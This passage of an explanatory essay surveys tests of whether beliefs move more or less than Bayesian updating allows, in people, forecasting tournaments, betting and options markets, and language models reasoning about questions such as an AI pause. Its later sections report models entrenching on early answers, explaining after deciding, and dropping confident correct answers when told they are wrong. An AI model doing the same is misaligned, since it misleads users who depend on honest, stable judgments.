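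where k was 0.88 and β was 0.76 in the first experiment. By this formula, people would treat a true ratio of 1.2 as about 1.27. The values from the other two experiments give about 1.37 and 1.22. All three are far below the 3 in the alternating example. The card and basketball experiments also found only modest base-rate neglect, with values of A between about 0.94 and 0.98. A strategist with errors of this size would still flip after each of a series of balanced arguments, but her credence would stay between about 0.46 and 0.58. Swings between 0.7 and 0.3 require either much stronger evidence or much larger errors than people made with cards.

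Market prices show the same pattern when real money is at stake. The 2023 draft by Augenblick and colleagues uses more than five million transactions on the betting exchange Betfair and the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody can observe the strength of each piece of news in these markets, so they used the time remaining as a substitute. A goal early in a match is usually weaker evidence of who will win than one near the end, and today's share prices are weak evidence of where the index will be in three months. In the betting data, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction early in the game and fell below it at some later point in all five sports. In the options data, the switch came about ten trading days before expiry.

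They also compared average movement with average uncertainty reduction across 24 stages of each event. For Bayesians, each extra unit of uncertainty reduction should come with one extra unit of movement. It came with between 0.81 and 0.95 units for the sports and 0.73 for the options, after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk.

Participants in the card experiment also bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones when they could buy cards before guessing. They reacted less to three cards shown together than to a single card with the same total strength. Someone who reads a lot of arguments and shares these habits will collect too many weak ones, and may react more to a single strong argument than to several weaker ones that together are just as strong.

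### Whether a clever argument is a weak signal

Augenblick and colleagues state that their theory requires people to pay attention to the signal, easily see which way it points, form a reasonable estimate of its strength and know that the estimate is imperfect. A clever argument that a pause in AI development would backfire certainly gets attention, but the other three conditions are less likely to hold.

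An argument can be evidence against its own conclusion, even though the conclusion makes the direction of the evidence seem obvious. Suppose a gifted critic spends months looking for the best case against a pause and finds only a mediocre one. Her argument concludes that a pause is harmful, but her failure to find a better one is evidence that a pause is not harmful. When people are unsure whether a signal supports or weakens a claim, the theory generally predicts that they will react too little to it.

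The strength estimate is also likely to be biased. A card's strength depends on one proportion, but an argument's strength depends on whether its premises are true, whether the conclusion follows, how large the effect is and how the person making it came across it. Readers may judge all of this by how fluent the argument is. If they all attend to the same striking feature, they will make the same mistake, and a whole community could change its mind at once. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, find that people who neglect several features of a signal can overreact to strong signals as well as weak ones. The 64% switching point is therefore not a safe guide for arguments.

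Recent experiments with real arguments show something about who changes their mind, but little about whether they change it too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how far persuaders could shift people's answers and confidence. In three experiments combined, persuaders succeeded 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in a person's score for enjoying effortful thinking. This may be because people had to interpret and answer fluent arguments packed with information in order to resist them. The result fits the card experiment, where people who scored lower on a test of reflection misjudged signal strength more.

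Past experience with arguments may also affect how people respond to new ones. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations with an AI system that reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was smaller for people who agreed more strongly that the counterarguments they had heard before were weak, by about 3.5 points per standard deviation of agreement, but the statistical support for this difference was inconclusive. These people may have learned to expect weak arguments and discounted the new ones, or they may discount any evidence against their views.

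Neither study had a Bayesian standard for how far an argument should move someone. Albertazzi and colleagues had one, and found that people who read story clues made larger errors on the informative signals than people who saw the same evidence as coloured balls. Unlike arguments about AI strategy, though, their clues came with stated probabilities. Overreaction to clever arguments is therefore plausible, but nobody has yet measured its size.

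### Arguments that someone went looking for

The strength of an argument also depends on how it reached the listener. Suppose ten considerations bear on a policy, and each points in favour with probability 6/11 if the policy does more good than harm and 5/11 if it does not. If a consideration is picked at random and turns out to be favourable, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. An advocate who searches all ten for a favourable one will succeed more than 99.7% of the time whether the policy is good or bad, so although her argument may have the same content, its likelihood ratio is about 1.002.

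If a speaker presents three arguments, and the listener knows that she examined ten and would have used every favourable one, the other seven must count against her claim. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.2³/1.2⁷, or about 0.48. A listener who starts at 0.5 should fall to 0.33, while one who takes the three arguments at face value rises to 0.63.

Yudkowsky calls this problem filtered evidence. In his example, a clever arguer hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond mentions only the signs that it does. The buyer should ask what other signs the arguer would have mentioned if they were present. Benjamin and colleagues analyse a persuader who can reveal or withhold one piece of evidence, and find that a Bayesian audience treats silence as a sign that the persuader had either unfavourable evidence or none.

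The results change if the audience neglects its earlier beliefs. A persuader who is content with the audience's current view may hide even favourable evidence, because any new information would weaken that view. A persuader who faces a hostile audience may reveal evidence against her own side, because it would make the audience less certain. In a debate about AI policy, someone who wants to stop a confident opponent from acting might therefore only need to keep giving that opponent new information.

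A strategist can filter her own evidence by the order in which she searches for it. After she concludes that a pause would help, she will naturally look for objections, and in a subject this complicated she will almost always find one. Then she looks for replies to the objection, so the arguments on her ladder alternate. If she could predict that she would find an opposing argument, the fact that she found one tells her almost nothing, and a Bayesian would respond only to how good the argument was compared with what she expected. Even the small swings between 0.545 and 0.5 in the earlier example would then be too large.

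She could allow for this by treating the fact that she was convinced as the evidence. Suppose skilled arguers convince her 90% of the time when they are right and 75% of the time when they are wrong. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, however overwhelming the argument feels. Remaining unconvinced has a ratio of 0.1/0.25, or 0.4, which is much stronger evidence in the other direction.

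The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described an extreme case in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals devastating, but the replies to them convinced him again. He concluded that false arguments about ancient history sounded as convincing to him as true ones, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true, and he decided to trust the professors.

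This policy stops the reversals, but a person who gives every argument a likelihood ratio of 1 will pass the movement test and never correct a mistake. The policy also works best in fields with an established body of experts, and the people who have thought hardest about AI strategy disagree with each other and sometimes change their own minds. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models partial distrust, in which someone is told how reliable a signal is but suspects that it may be uninformative. In every experiment the model allows, she reacts less to surprising news than the stated reliability would justify. This is an improvement if her suspicion is correct. Otherwise it slows her learning, and the effect is largest when she has the most to learn.

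## What the tests find in human forecasters and markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to three large records of changing probabilities: volunteers' forecasts of world events, win probabilities from the baseball website Fangraphs, and prices on Betfair, where people bet against each other.

| Source of the credences | Events | Credences | Average excess movement per change | Normalised excess movement |
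|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical forecasters | 291 | 593,218 | +0.0137 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs algorithm | 11,753 | 926,083 | −0.0002 | 0.931 |
| Betfair prices | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | +0.0004 | 1.046 |

All of these deviations from 1 are very unlikely to be due to chance. But with millions of observations, even a trivial deviation is statistically significant, so the sizes of the deviations matter more.

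### Forecasters of world events

The forecasts came from a tournament, with data from 2011 to 2014. The organisers recruited 3,408 people through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Forecasters chose their questions and could revise their answers at any time. On average, each forecaster covered 55 events and gave a little over two credences per event. Most forecasters did not return to record the outcome, so Augenblick and Rabin added it to each stream as a final credence of 0 or 1.

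These forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty could justify, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement. The same news often moves many forecasters at once, which makes their errors correlated. After allowing for this, the average excess movement was still about four standard errors above zero.

Without the added outcomes, the normalised figure rises to 1.32, so the revisions violated the martingale property even before the outcomes were known. The averages also imply that about three fifths of the total excess came at the last step, when the outcome replaced the final forecast. Excess movement at that step is a sign of overconfidence, meaning that, on average, events people called likely happened less often than they had said, or events they called unlikely happened more often.

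Excess movement was also a fairly stable personal trait. The correlation between people's excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of assessments. The overall correlation is lower partly because a person's excess movement can't be measured precisely from a few credences.

Random reporting errors would have to be large to explain the excess. Noise adds twice its variance to the measured movement at each step, so the errors would need an average standard deviation of about 0.08. Errors have to be smaller near 0 and 1, so Augenblick and Rabin estimate that someone whose true credence is 0.5 would need a standard deviation of 0.13. She would then report a number below 0.37 or above 0.63 about a third of the time, even if she had learned nothing. Augenblick and Rabin reasonably find this implausible, though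 errors half as large would still account for a quarter of the excess. The stability of the trait does not rule out noise, because some people may report carelessly all year.

### Whether small, frequent updates make people accurate

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, asked which updating habits are associated with good forecasts. They studied 515 people from the same tournament who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The study covered four seasons and 481 questions, half of which lasted 81 days or less.

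They measured accuracy with the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared error of a forecast. In their version, a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. To avoid measuring habits and accuracy on the same events, they randomly split each person's questions in half, measured habits on one half, and used them to predict accuracy on the other. They repeated this fifty times.

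People who made smaller updates were more accurate, and so were people who updated more often. The table shows an untrained forecaster's predicted score when one habit varies by a standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

| Habit | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of update, in percentage points | 10 (score 0.33) | 20 (score 0.36) | 31 (score 0.39) |
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (score 0.39) | 1.7 (score 0.36) | 2.8 (score 0.33) |

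Both habits were very stable across questions, and update size still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. This also held among 175 "superforecasters", people who had finished a season in the top 2%. They averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

Making small updates and updating often seem to relate to accuracy in different ways. People who made small updates were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. They also followed more links to news stories and knew more about politics, which suggests that they improved by taking in more information.

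Atanasov and colleagues tested whether small updates themselves cause accuracy by recalculating each person's last forecast as if all their updates had been up to 30% smaller. This made the average score as much as 4% worse. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved it by 0.3%, and 65% of people would have done better with larger updates. The researchers therefore warn against simply advising people to make small updates.

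This looks like mild underreaction, but the same researchers found too much movement when they applied the movement test. Average excess movement per question was 0.074 for people whose updates were larger than the median and 0.006 for the rest, which is close to the Bayesian value of zero. Part of this gap follows from the definition of movement as a sum of squared updates. Frequent updaters had less excess movement than infrequent ones (0.024 against 0.044), so updating often does not explain the excess.

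Poor first forecasts could explain both results. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.7 when the evidence supports only 0.5, and later comes down to 0.55. She has corrected too little, but the move still adds 0.06 to her excess movement. The tournament's figure of 1.20 may therefore reflect overconfident starting points as much as overreaction to news.

The organisers assigned training at random, which gives some evidence about whether smaller updates improve accuracy. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened), average different sources and update on new information. Trained forecasters scored roughly 8% to 10% better and made updates that were 12% smaller. The researchers estimated that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. However, the organisers did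 not randomise update size. If training mainly improved first forecasts, it would have produced both smaller updates and better scores, even if update size itself had no effect on accuracy.

### Community forecasts on Metaculus

Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, applied the test to Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' forecasts into one community prediction for each question. He examined 5,335 questions, using only the second half of each question's life because he expected early predictions to be less reliable. He concluded that he could not reject Bayesian updating.

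The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Grilo tested each question separately and averaged the p-values, which came to 0.425. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the forecasts are Bayesian. A test on a single question can rarely detect a bias, and averaging the p-values from thousands of such tests does not solve that problem. Grilo also averaged the normalised figures for individual questions and got −43.1, which is meaningless because uncertainty barely changed on many questions.

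Grilo's averages are more useful as a ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, which is about 1.25 (0.0238/0.0191) for all questions and about 1.52 (0.0219/0.0144) for the 199 questions in the artificial intelligence category. Both ratios suggest too much movement, but Grilo did not calculate a margin of error for the pooled data, so chance could be responsible. A community prediction can also move because different people are forecasting, even if no individual has changed her mind.

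Grilo found that community predictions were less accurate on questions with more excess movement, with a correlation of 0.26 between excess movement and the Brier score. Charles Dillon, who commented on the analysis, pointed out that surprising news would cause this. Surprising news moves forecasts and makes the earlier ones score worse. Perfect Bayesians would show a positive correlation too, since their excess movement is positive on questions where events reverse a confident forecast. In the AI category the correlation was 0.36, but it was based on 33 questions. It was also the only one of 17 correlations to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance.

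### A baseball algorithm and a betting exchange

Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its algorithm uses the share of games that teams in a similar situation went on to win over about the previous ten years. In a 2008 game, for example, a home run that tied the score in the eighth inning raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Across the 2006 to 2010 seasons, the estimates moved about 7% too little given how much uncertainty fell.

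Augenblick and Rabin suggest three possible reasons:

- The game may have changed. If a late lead is safer than it used to be, old results will make the algorithm too cautious about the leading team.
- Some situations are rare. An average over a few past games is noisy, so the estimates will jump around too much.
- The algorithm may forget how a game reached its present score. Suppose a team always wins after leading 2–0, but teams leading 2–1 win only 75% of the time. If the opponent of a team that is 2–0 up then scores, the estimate drops from 100% to 75%, although this team is still certain to win.

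Noise and the forgetting in this example would both push the normalised figure above 1, so the observed 0.931 best fits the explanation about safer leads, though Augenblick and Rabin did not test it. They note that the algorithm is well calibrated even though it fails the movement test.

The Betfair data cover bets placed during matches in five sports from 2006 to 2014. Augenblick and Rabin treat the win probability implied by a price on the exchange as the market's belief. They kept one transaction per minute to limit trading noise. The normalised figure was 1.046, and it fell to 1.012 when they also removed very small trades. With those trades removed, it ranged from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football. Removing every trade below a tenth of the average size lowered the American football figure to 1.07, which suggests that small trades caused much of its excess.

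The market came much closer to the Bayesian standard than the individual forecasters did. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that combining many people's opinions may reduce individual errors. Their data can't show whether this explains the difference, because the forecasters answered questions about world politics while the bettors watched live sport, where the score and the time left are visible.

### How opposite errors cancel

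An average near 1 can also hide large errors. Basketball's 0.99 looks almost perfect, but it combines the early overreaction and late underreaction that Augenblick and colleagues found in the betting data. The line they fitted for basketball was

$$\text{average movement} = 0.0018 + 0.806 \times \text{average uncertainty reduction}$$

For Bayesians the intercept would be 0 and the slope would be 1. The line predicts movement of about 0.0058 in a stage where uncertainty falls by 0.005, which is 17% too much, and about 0.0179 in a stage where it falls by 0.02, which is 10% too little. These errors nearly cancel when added across stages.

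The switch came around the end of the third quarter, as it did for the basketball fans in the experiment. An observer who tested only complete games would have missed a bias that appears in both. Biases can also cancel across people, if some members of a group overreact and others hardly update. The observer should therefore test early and late periods separately, do the same for different people, and choose these divisions before looking at the results.

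### Share prices

Early tests of share prices depended on assumptions about how investors discount future money, as Cochrane objected. *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) avoids most of this difficulty by using options on the S&P 500 share index. An option's payoff depends on where the index stands on a fixed date, so combining options gives the market price of a bet that pays $1 if the index finishes within a certain range.

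That price reflects risk preferences as well as credences, because a dollar is usually worth more to investors after a fall in the market. Augenblick and Lazarus compare pairs of neighbouring outcomes, such as returns of roughly 0% and 5%. Let q be the probability of the lower return that prices imply, given that one of the two occurs, and let φ be how many times more investors value a dollar after the lower return. The investors' actual credence in the lower return is then

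$$p = \frac{q}{\varphi + (1-\varphi)q}$$

For rational investors with a constant φ of at least 1, the average excess movement in q cannot exceed q(q − p), where q and p are the starting values. If q starts at 0.5 and φ is 3, then p is 0.25 and the limit is 0.125. As φ grows, the limit rises toward q², which is 0.25 in this example. Risk preferences can therefore explain only a limited amount of excess movement.

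Prices from 1996 to 2018 routinely broke these limits. Meeting the general limit required implausible values of φ, and in many cases no value could meet a tighter version that makes stronger assumptions about the evidence. Even a φ of 3 between returns five percentage points apart corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 40, several times what economists usually consider reasonable.

Augenblick and Lazarus also addressed the main alternative explanations. They estimated trading noise from minute-by-minute prices on 30 randomly chosen days and subtracted its effect. They proved that a wrong starting belief has the same effect as a different φ, so it would not generally push movement past the limits. In their simulations, rational learning about φ added very little movement. Excess movement was strongly related to indicators of overreaction and had no detectable relation to volatility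 in investors' attitudes to risk. They conclude that overreaction probably plays a part. Their findings are better evidence of faulty updating than the tournament result, which poor starting credences might explain.

*Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2025), the newest version of the work, keeps the main advantage that an observer does not need to know the true probabilities.

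### From three-month questions to questions of strategy

The options data are the closest parallel to long-range strategy. Augenblick and colleagues found that several months before an option expired, the beliefs implied by option prices kept moving back and forth, while uncertainty fell by an amount indistinguishable from zero. People who follow daily AI news while judging a policy's effects over decades are in a similar position. If they react as investors do, their beliefs will move too much. But investors usually know whether news is good or bad for share prices, while strategists often cannot tell in which direction a new argument or event should move their beliefs.

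The tournament results are harder to apply to AI strategy. The forecasters could see their scores and rank throughout the season, and most of their questions had a clear answer within a few months. Someone who judges whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm may never receive a score, so she has less chance to discover that she overreacts. Her excess movement could well exceed 20%, but none of these studies measured people without feedback. Atanasov and colleagues also note that their mostly American forecasters answered questions about other countries, which probably aroused less political passion than domestic questions would have.

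The link between small updates and accuracy may also depend on the type of question. In 73% of the tournament's questions, timing mattered and the status quo survived, as when a leader remained in office past a certain date. On those questions, a forecaster could do well by lowering her probability of change a little each week. On the remaining questions, the estimated link was a third as strong and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero, although they had fewer forecasters to study. Few strategic judgments have a deadline that makes gradual revision so reliable.

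Atanasov and colleagues propose using people's updating habits to identify good judges when the answers lie far in the future and no record of accuracy exists. They extend the idea to whole fields, suggesting that large swings in nutritional advice about saturated fat and sugar may reflect a shortage of reliable evidence. For strategists, this would mean measuring their updating habits on questions that resolve soon and using the results to judge how much to trust their views on questions that won't. These habits were stable across geopolitical questions, but nobody has tested whether they carry over to judgments about strategy.

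## What the tests find in language models

Language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an observer can track a model's confidence as it reasons. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this by measuring the probability of each possible answer as the text grows. Two studies have applied martingale tests to models' reasoning. One found entrenchment, and the other found the opposite, overreaction.

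Both tests require a number that represents a model's belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, checked whether such a number exists. They asked each model 16 questions about the same case, such as whether a patient needs a kidney test, and tried to predict the answers from a single hidden credence. This worked well for the most capable models. For the best of them, one plainly stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

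### Evidence of entrenchment

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, on three kinds of question. The first was forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. The second was opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people invite counterarguments. For the third, the model had to decide whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, based on its abstract and reviews.

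The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were. They gave the written reasoning to a second model, usually GPT-4o, which acted as a judge and assigned a probability after each step, as well as one before the first step. They then fitted a line across many questions:

$$p' - p = \beta_0 + M\,p + \text{error}$$

Here p is the earlier credence, p′ is the later one and β₀ is a constant. The slope M is the Martingale Score, which averages zero for a Bayesian because of the martingale property. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is entrenchment. A negative score means that credences tend to return toward the middle.

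The score is closely related to excess movement. If credences neither rise nor fall on average, averaging the one-step formula (2p − 1)(p − p′) gives

$$\text{average excess movement} = -2M \times \text{variance of } p$$

A positive Martingale Score therefore goes with negative excess movement.

When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect can accumulate. If the score stayed at 0.1, the average gap between questions that started at 0.4 and 0.6 would grow from 0.20 to 0.32 in five steps.

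Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made almost no difference. The average score was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. Having a model debate a copy of itself worked better for forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but all 18 scores for paper reviews were positive.

Entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. Among setups that used step-by-step reasoning, an entrenchment score near zero corresponded to an average squared error just under 0.25, the error from always answering 50%, while a score of 0.04 corresponded to an error above 0.25. The researchers found no such relationship for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

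Good reasoning can also produce a positive score. Suppose statements with an initial credence of 0.6 are true 70% of the time, and those with 0.4 are true 30% of the time. Reasoning that corrects this overcaution will raise credence in the first group and lower it in the second, which improves accuracy and gives a positive score. He and colleagues did find a small average movement toward the truth. Initial overcaution could therefore explain some of the effect, but it does not explain why higher scores went with worse forecasts.

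The judge, GPT-4o, is another possible source of error. It received all the steps at once, with instructions to score each one using only what came before. If the conclusion influenced its early scores, those scores would lean toward the final answer, and even a Bayesian's reasoning would produce a positive slope. Two human evaluators largely agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they did the same task and could have made the same mistake.

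### Evidence of overreaction

Akke and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to search for the best combination of ingredients or conditions, such as the solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed three to ten experiments and then saw the results, which the researchers looked up in existing data. The seven datasets covered proteins, peptides, chemical reactions, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts.

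The prompts varied in how much chemistry they revealed. Some named the real substances, and others used generic labels but usually still described the substances' properties. A third version disguised the task completely, so the model chose between options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. First, they used GPT-5-mini as a judge to read the reasoning from each round and assign each option a probability of belonging to the best combination. Second, they inferred beliefs from how often each option appeared in the model's proposed experiments. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 reasoning traces. The researchers left the metal catalysts dataset out of this analysis because its mixtures of ingredients made beliefs too hard to score.

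Excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative in every round and with all three kinds of prompt. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds.

The first results should usually teach a model the most, so a large first change is not necessarily an error. A confident but mistaken opinion about chemistry could also cause excess movement in the first round. But the overreaction was similar when the prompts were disguised so that the model couldn't apply its opinions about chemistry, and the overreaction continued in later rounds.

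Both measures of belief have weaknesses. The probabilities were clearly overconfident when compared with the full data, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or the judge was responsible. If a judge reads moderate opinions as near certainties, its scores will tend to fall back later, which looks like overreaction. The measure based on actions doesn't use a judge, but good experimenters sometimes test an option to learn about it, even when they don't think it is the best. Changes in which options a model tests may therefore exaggerate how much its beliefs have changed.

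### Why uncorrected tests find overreaction in a rational agent

Random errors in measured credences inflate excess movement, and they also bias the Martingale Score. If a judge happens to score the earlier credence too high, the measured change will be too low by the same amount. High scores will then seem to fall and low ones to rise. For a Bayesian whose true credences have variance V, errors with variance σ² produce an average slope of about

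$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the true credences and 0.1 for the errors, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. Its magnitude is larger than the average entrenchment He and colleagues found in any of their three areas.

Akke and colleagues corrected the slope by bringing in the credence from one step earlier:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_{t+1}-p_t,\;p_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(p_t,\;p_{t-1})}$$

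Cov stands for covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The error in the earlier credence is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so the errors no longer create a slope.

The test for excess movement subtracted an estimate of the measurement noise. Two consecutive changes share the credence between them, so an error in that credence raises one change and lowers the other. A Bayesian's true changes are uncorrelated, so the product of two consecutive measured changes averages −σ², where σ² is the variance of the error in each measured credence. Multiplying this average by −2 gives 2σ², the amount to subtract at each step.

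They tested both corrections on 300 simulated searches by a perfectly rational agent, with noise added to its credences.

| Statistic | Predicted effect of noise | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.040 | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.001 |

After correction, neither statistic differed significantly from zero.

The correction to excess movement may also remove some real overreaction, because an agent that overreacts and then corrects itself makes consecutive changes in opposite directions, which the method treats as noise. Neither correction removes errors that persist from one round to the next, such as a judge's habit of exaggerating confidence.

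### Why the two studies disagree

Random noise does not explain the disagreement, because it lowers the Martingale Score. He et al. did not correct for noise, so their scores should understate entrenchment. A judge who could see the conclusion would have raised the score. In the laboratory study, the judge scored each round separately, so later rounds could not influence its earlier scores. This difference in method may explain some of the disagreement.

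The studies also differ in what the models had to react to. In the entrenchment study, a model that reasoned step by step had all its information before it started, and the only new text was its own. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that a model picks a hypothesis early and then tends to write text that agrees with it. An experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this. A model that can read images answered 200 problems, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier work still in view. After one repetition, its apparent confidence was close to 100%.

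Models can also recover from a false correction. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) interrupted a small reasoning model at 90 points where it already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem. They inserted a sentence with a wrong answer and a claim that the model had made an error. The model was right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning. The second figure is almost the same as without the interruption. However, a model can check its work in mathematics much more easily than it can check a judgment about strategy.

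Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to what they call context-stickiness, a tendency to stay close to the data already in the prompt. Their models kept proposing experiments similar to those in the table of past results. When the researchers removed the table and let models use the data only through a statistical tool, the models became much more willing to test uncertain options.

If models give too much weight to whatever text is in their context, that could explain both results. The text was their own reasoning in one study and a table of results in the other. Neither study tested this explanation by measuring the same models' beliefs with and without new data.

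The strength of the evidence may also matter. A few noisy results from a search with up to 159,129 options are often weak evidence, and people tend to overreact when evidence is weak. But the laboratory study did not compare weak evidence with strong evidence. The strength of the evidence also cannot explain entrenchment in models that received no new evidence while they reasoned.

Differences between the models are another possible explanation. The entrenchment study used older models, and DeepSeek R1, which was trained specifically to reason, showed much less entrenchment than the others.

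### Direct comparisons with Bayes' rule

Other researchers have calculated how far a model's beliefs should move and compared this with how far they did. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models with up to about 15 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. For example, they measured how learning about a person's tastes changed the odds a model gave that the person's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They calculated the correct change from the model's own estimates of how probable the evidence was if the favourite was Austen and if it was Shakespeare.

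In the models reported in detail, actual changes in belief correlated with the correct changes at between 0.48 and 0.74, and larger models generally did better. All the models changed their beliefs too little. In the best case, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 2. Part of this shortfall may come from measurement, because random errors in the estimated strength of the evidence would make a model seem less responsive than it is.

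Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found larger errors in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed each model part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The new probabilities typically differed from the Bayesian ones by 24 to 50 percentage points. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less well after seeing the extra information. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they might have done better with room to reason.

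Long interactions seem to make updating worse. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became smaller and less consistent with Bayes' rule as play continued. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, measured how models revised their answers to 4,975 problems when given outside evidence. Their formula resembles the one with two exponents, except that the prior and the evidence share the same exponent, α:

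$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds} \times \text{strength of evidence})^{\alpha}$$

It explained about 76% of the variation in the revised probabilities, and α was often lower in later rounds of prompting. An α below 1 means that the language model both neglects base rates and underreacts to new evidence.

Instructions can also change how a model updates its beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models came close to Bayesian updating by default in simulated trials. When the researchers described a bias and specified its size, the models reproduced it accurately. When told to follow Bayes' rule, the models still departed from it in some ways.

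Reasoning models do far better when a problem states its probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on fictional proteins and experiments so that the models could not rely on memory. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and remained consistent over ten or more pieces of data. When they could run code, they also came close to the right answer on problems that have no exact formula.

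These results suggest that the arithmetic of Bayes' rule is no longer the main obstacle. But questions about AI strategy don't come with likelihood ratios, so a model must estimate how strong an argument is, and perfect arithmetic does not correct an error in that estimate.

### Using a model to argue through a strategic question

Suppose a model is asked whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm. It starts out favouring a pause, reasons for twenty paragraphs and still favours one. Its stable answer may reflect entrenchment, especially since strategic questions resemble the opinions from r/ChangeMyView more than they resemble the forecasts, and those opinions had the highest average Martingale Score.

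The length of a model's argument adds little support for its answer if the model settled on that answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured models' confidence after each sentence as they solved problems. In one model, the largest rise in confidence was on average 4.6 times the next largest. A significant part of the reasoning came after the model had reached its final answer.

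If the user then pastes in an article against a pause and the model changes its mind, it may be overreacting to the newest text. Models sometimes change their answers without being given an argument. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they were more likely to keep the answers they were confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for this consistency and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini scored −0.17, so it tended to give up its more confident answers more readily than its less confident ones.

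A reversal midway through the reasoning is weaker evidence of a problem. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice and numerical questions, models changed their answer about three times per reasoning trace and soon changed back each time.

Chance also affects the final probability. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case and give five probabilities after each passage. About half the variation in these probabilities depended on which passage the model had written. If a model gives a user 0.6 one day and 0.4 the next, the difference may therefore come from random sampling rather than any relevant change.

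She can check for this by asking the same question in several new conversations, and by presenting the same arguments in different orders to see whether the last argument has too much influence. If the answer depends heavily on the order or on the model's own opening paragraph, she should give little weight to any single run.

Another approach is to use the model only to judge individual pieces of evidence. In *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, the model rates each item without seeing the others or the current probability, and a separate calculation combines the ratings. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar calculation:

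$$\log(\text{final odds}) = \log(\text{starting odds}) + \alpha \sum \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

An α below 1 reduces the weight of every item, which helps when several items partly repeat each other. For example, ten favourable arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.86 if α is 1, but only to 0.71 if α is 0.5.

If the model rates each argument separately, the order of the arguments no longer matters and the model's earlier conclusion cannot influence the ratings. The result will still be wrong if the model overstates an argument's strength, for example by treating a ratio of 1.2 as 3. Separate ratings also work better for independent news items than for a deliberation ladder, where an argument often makes sense only as a reply to the one before it.

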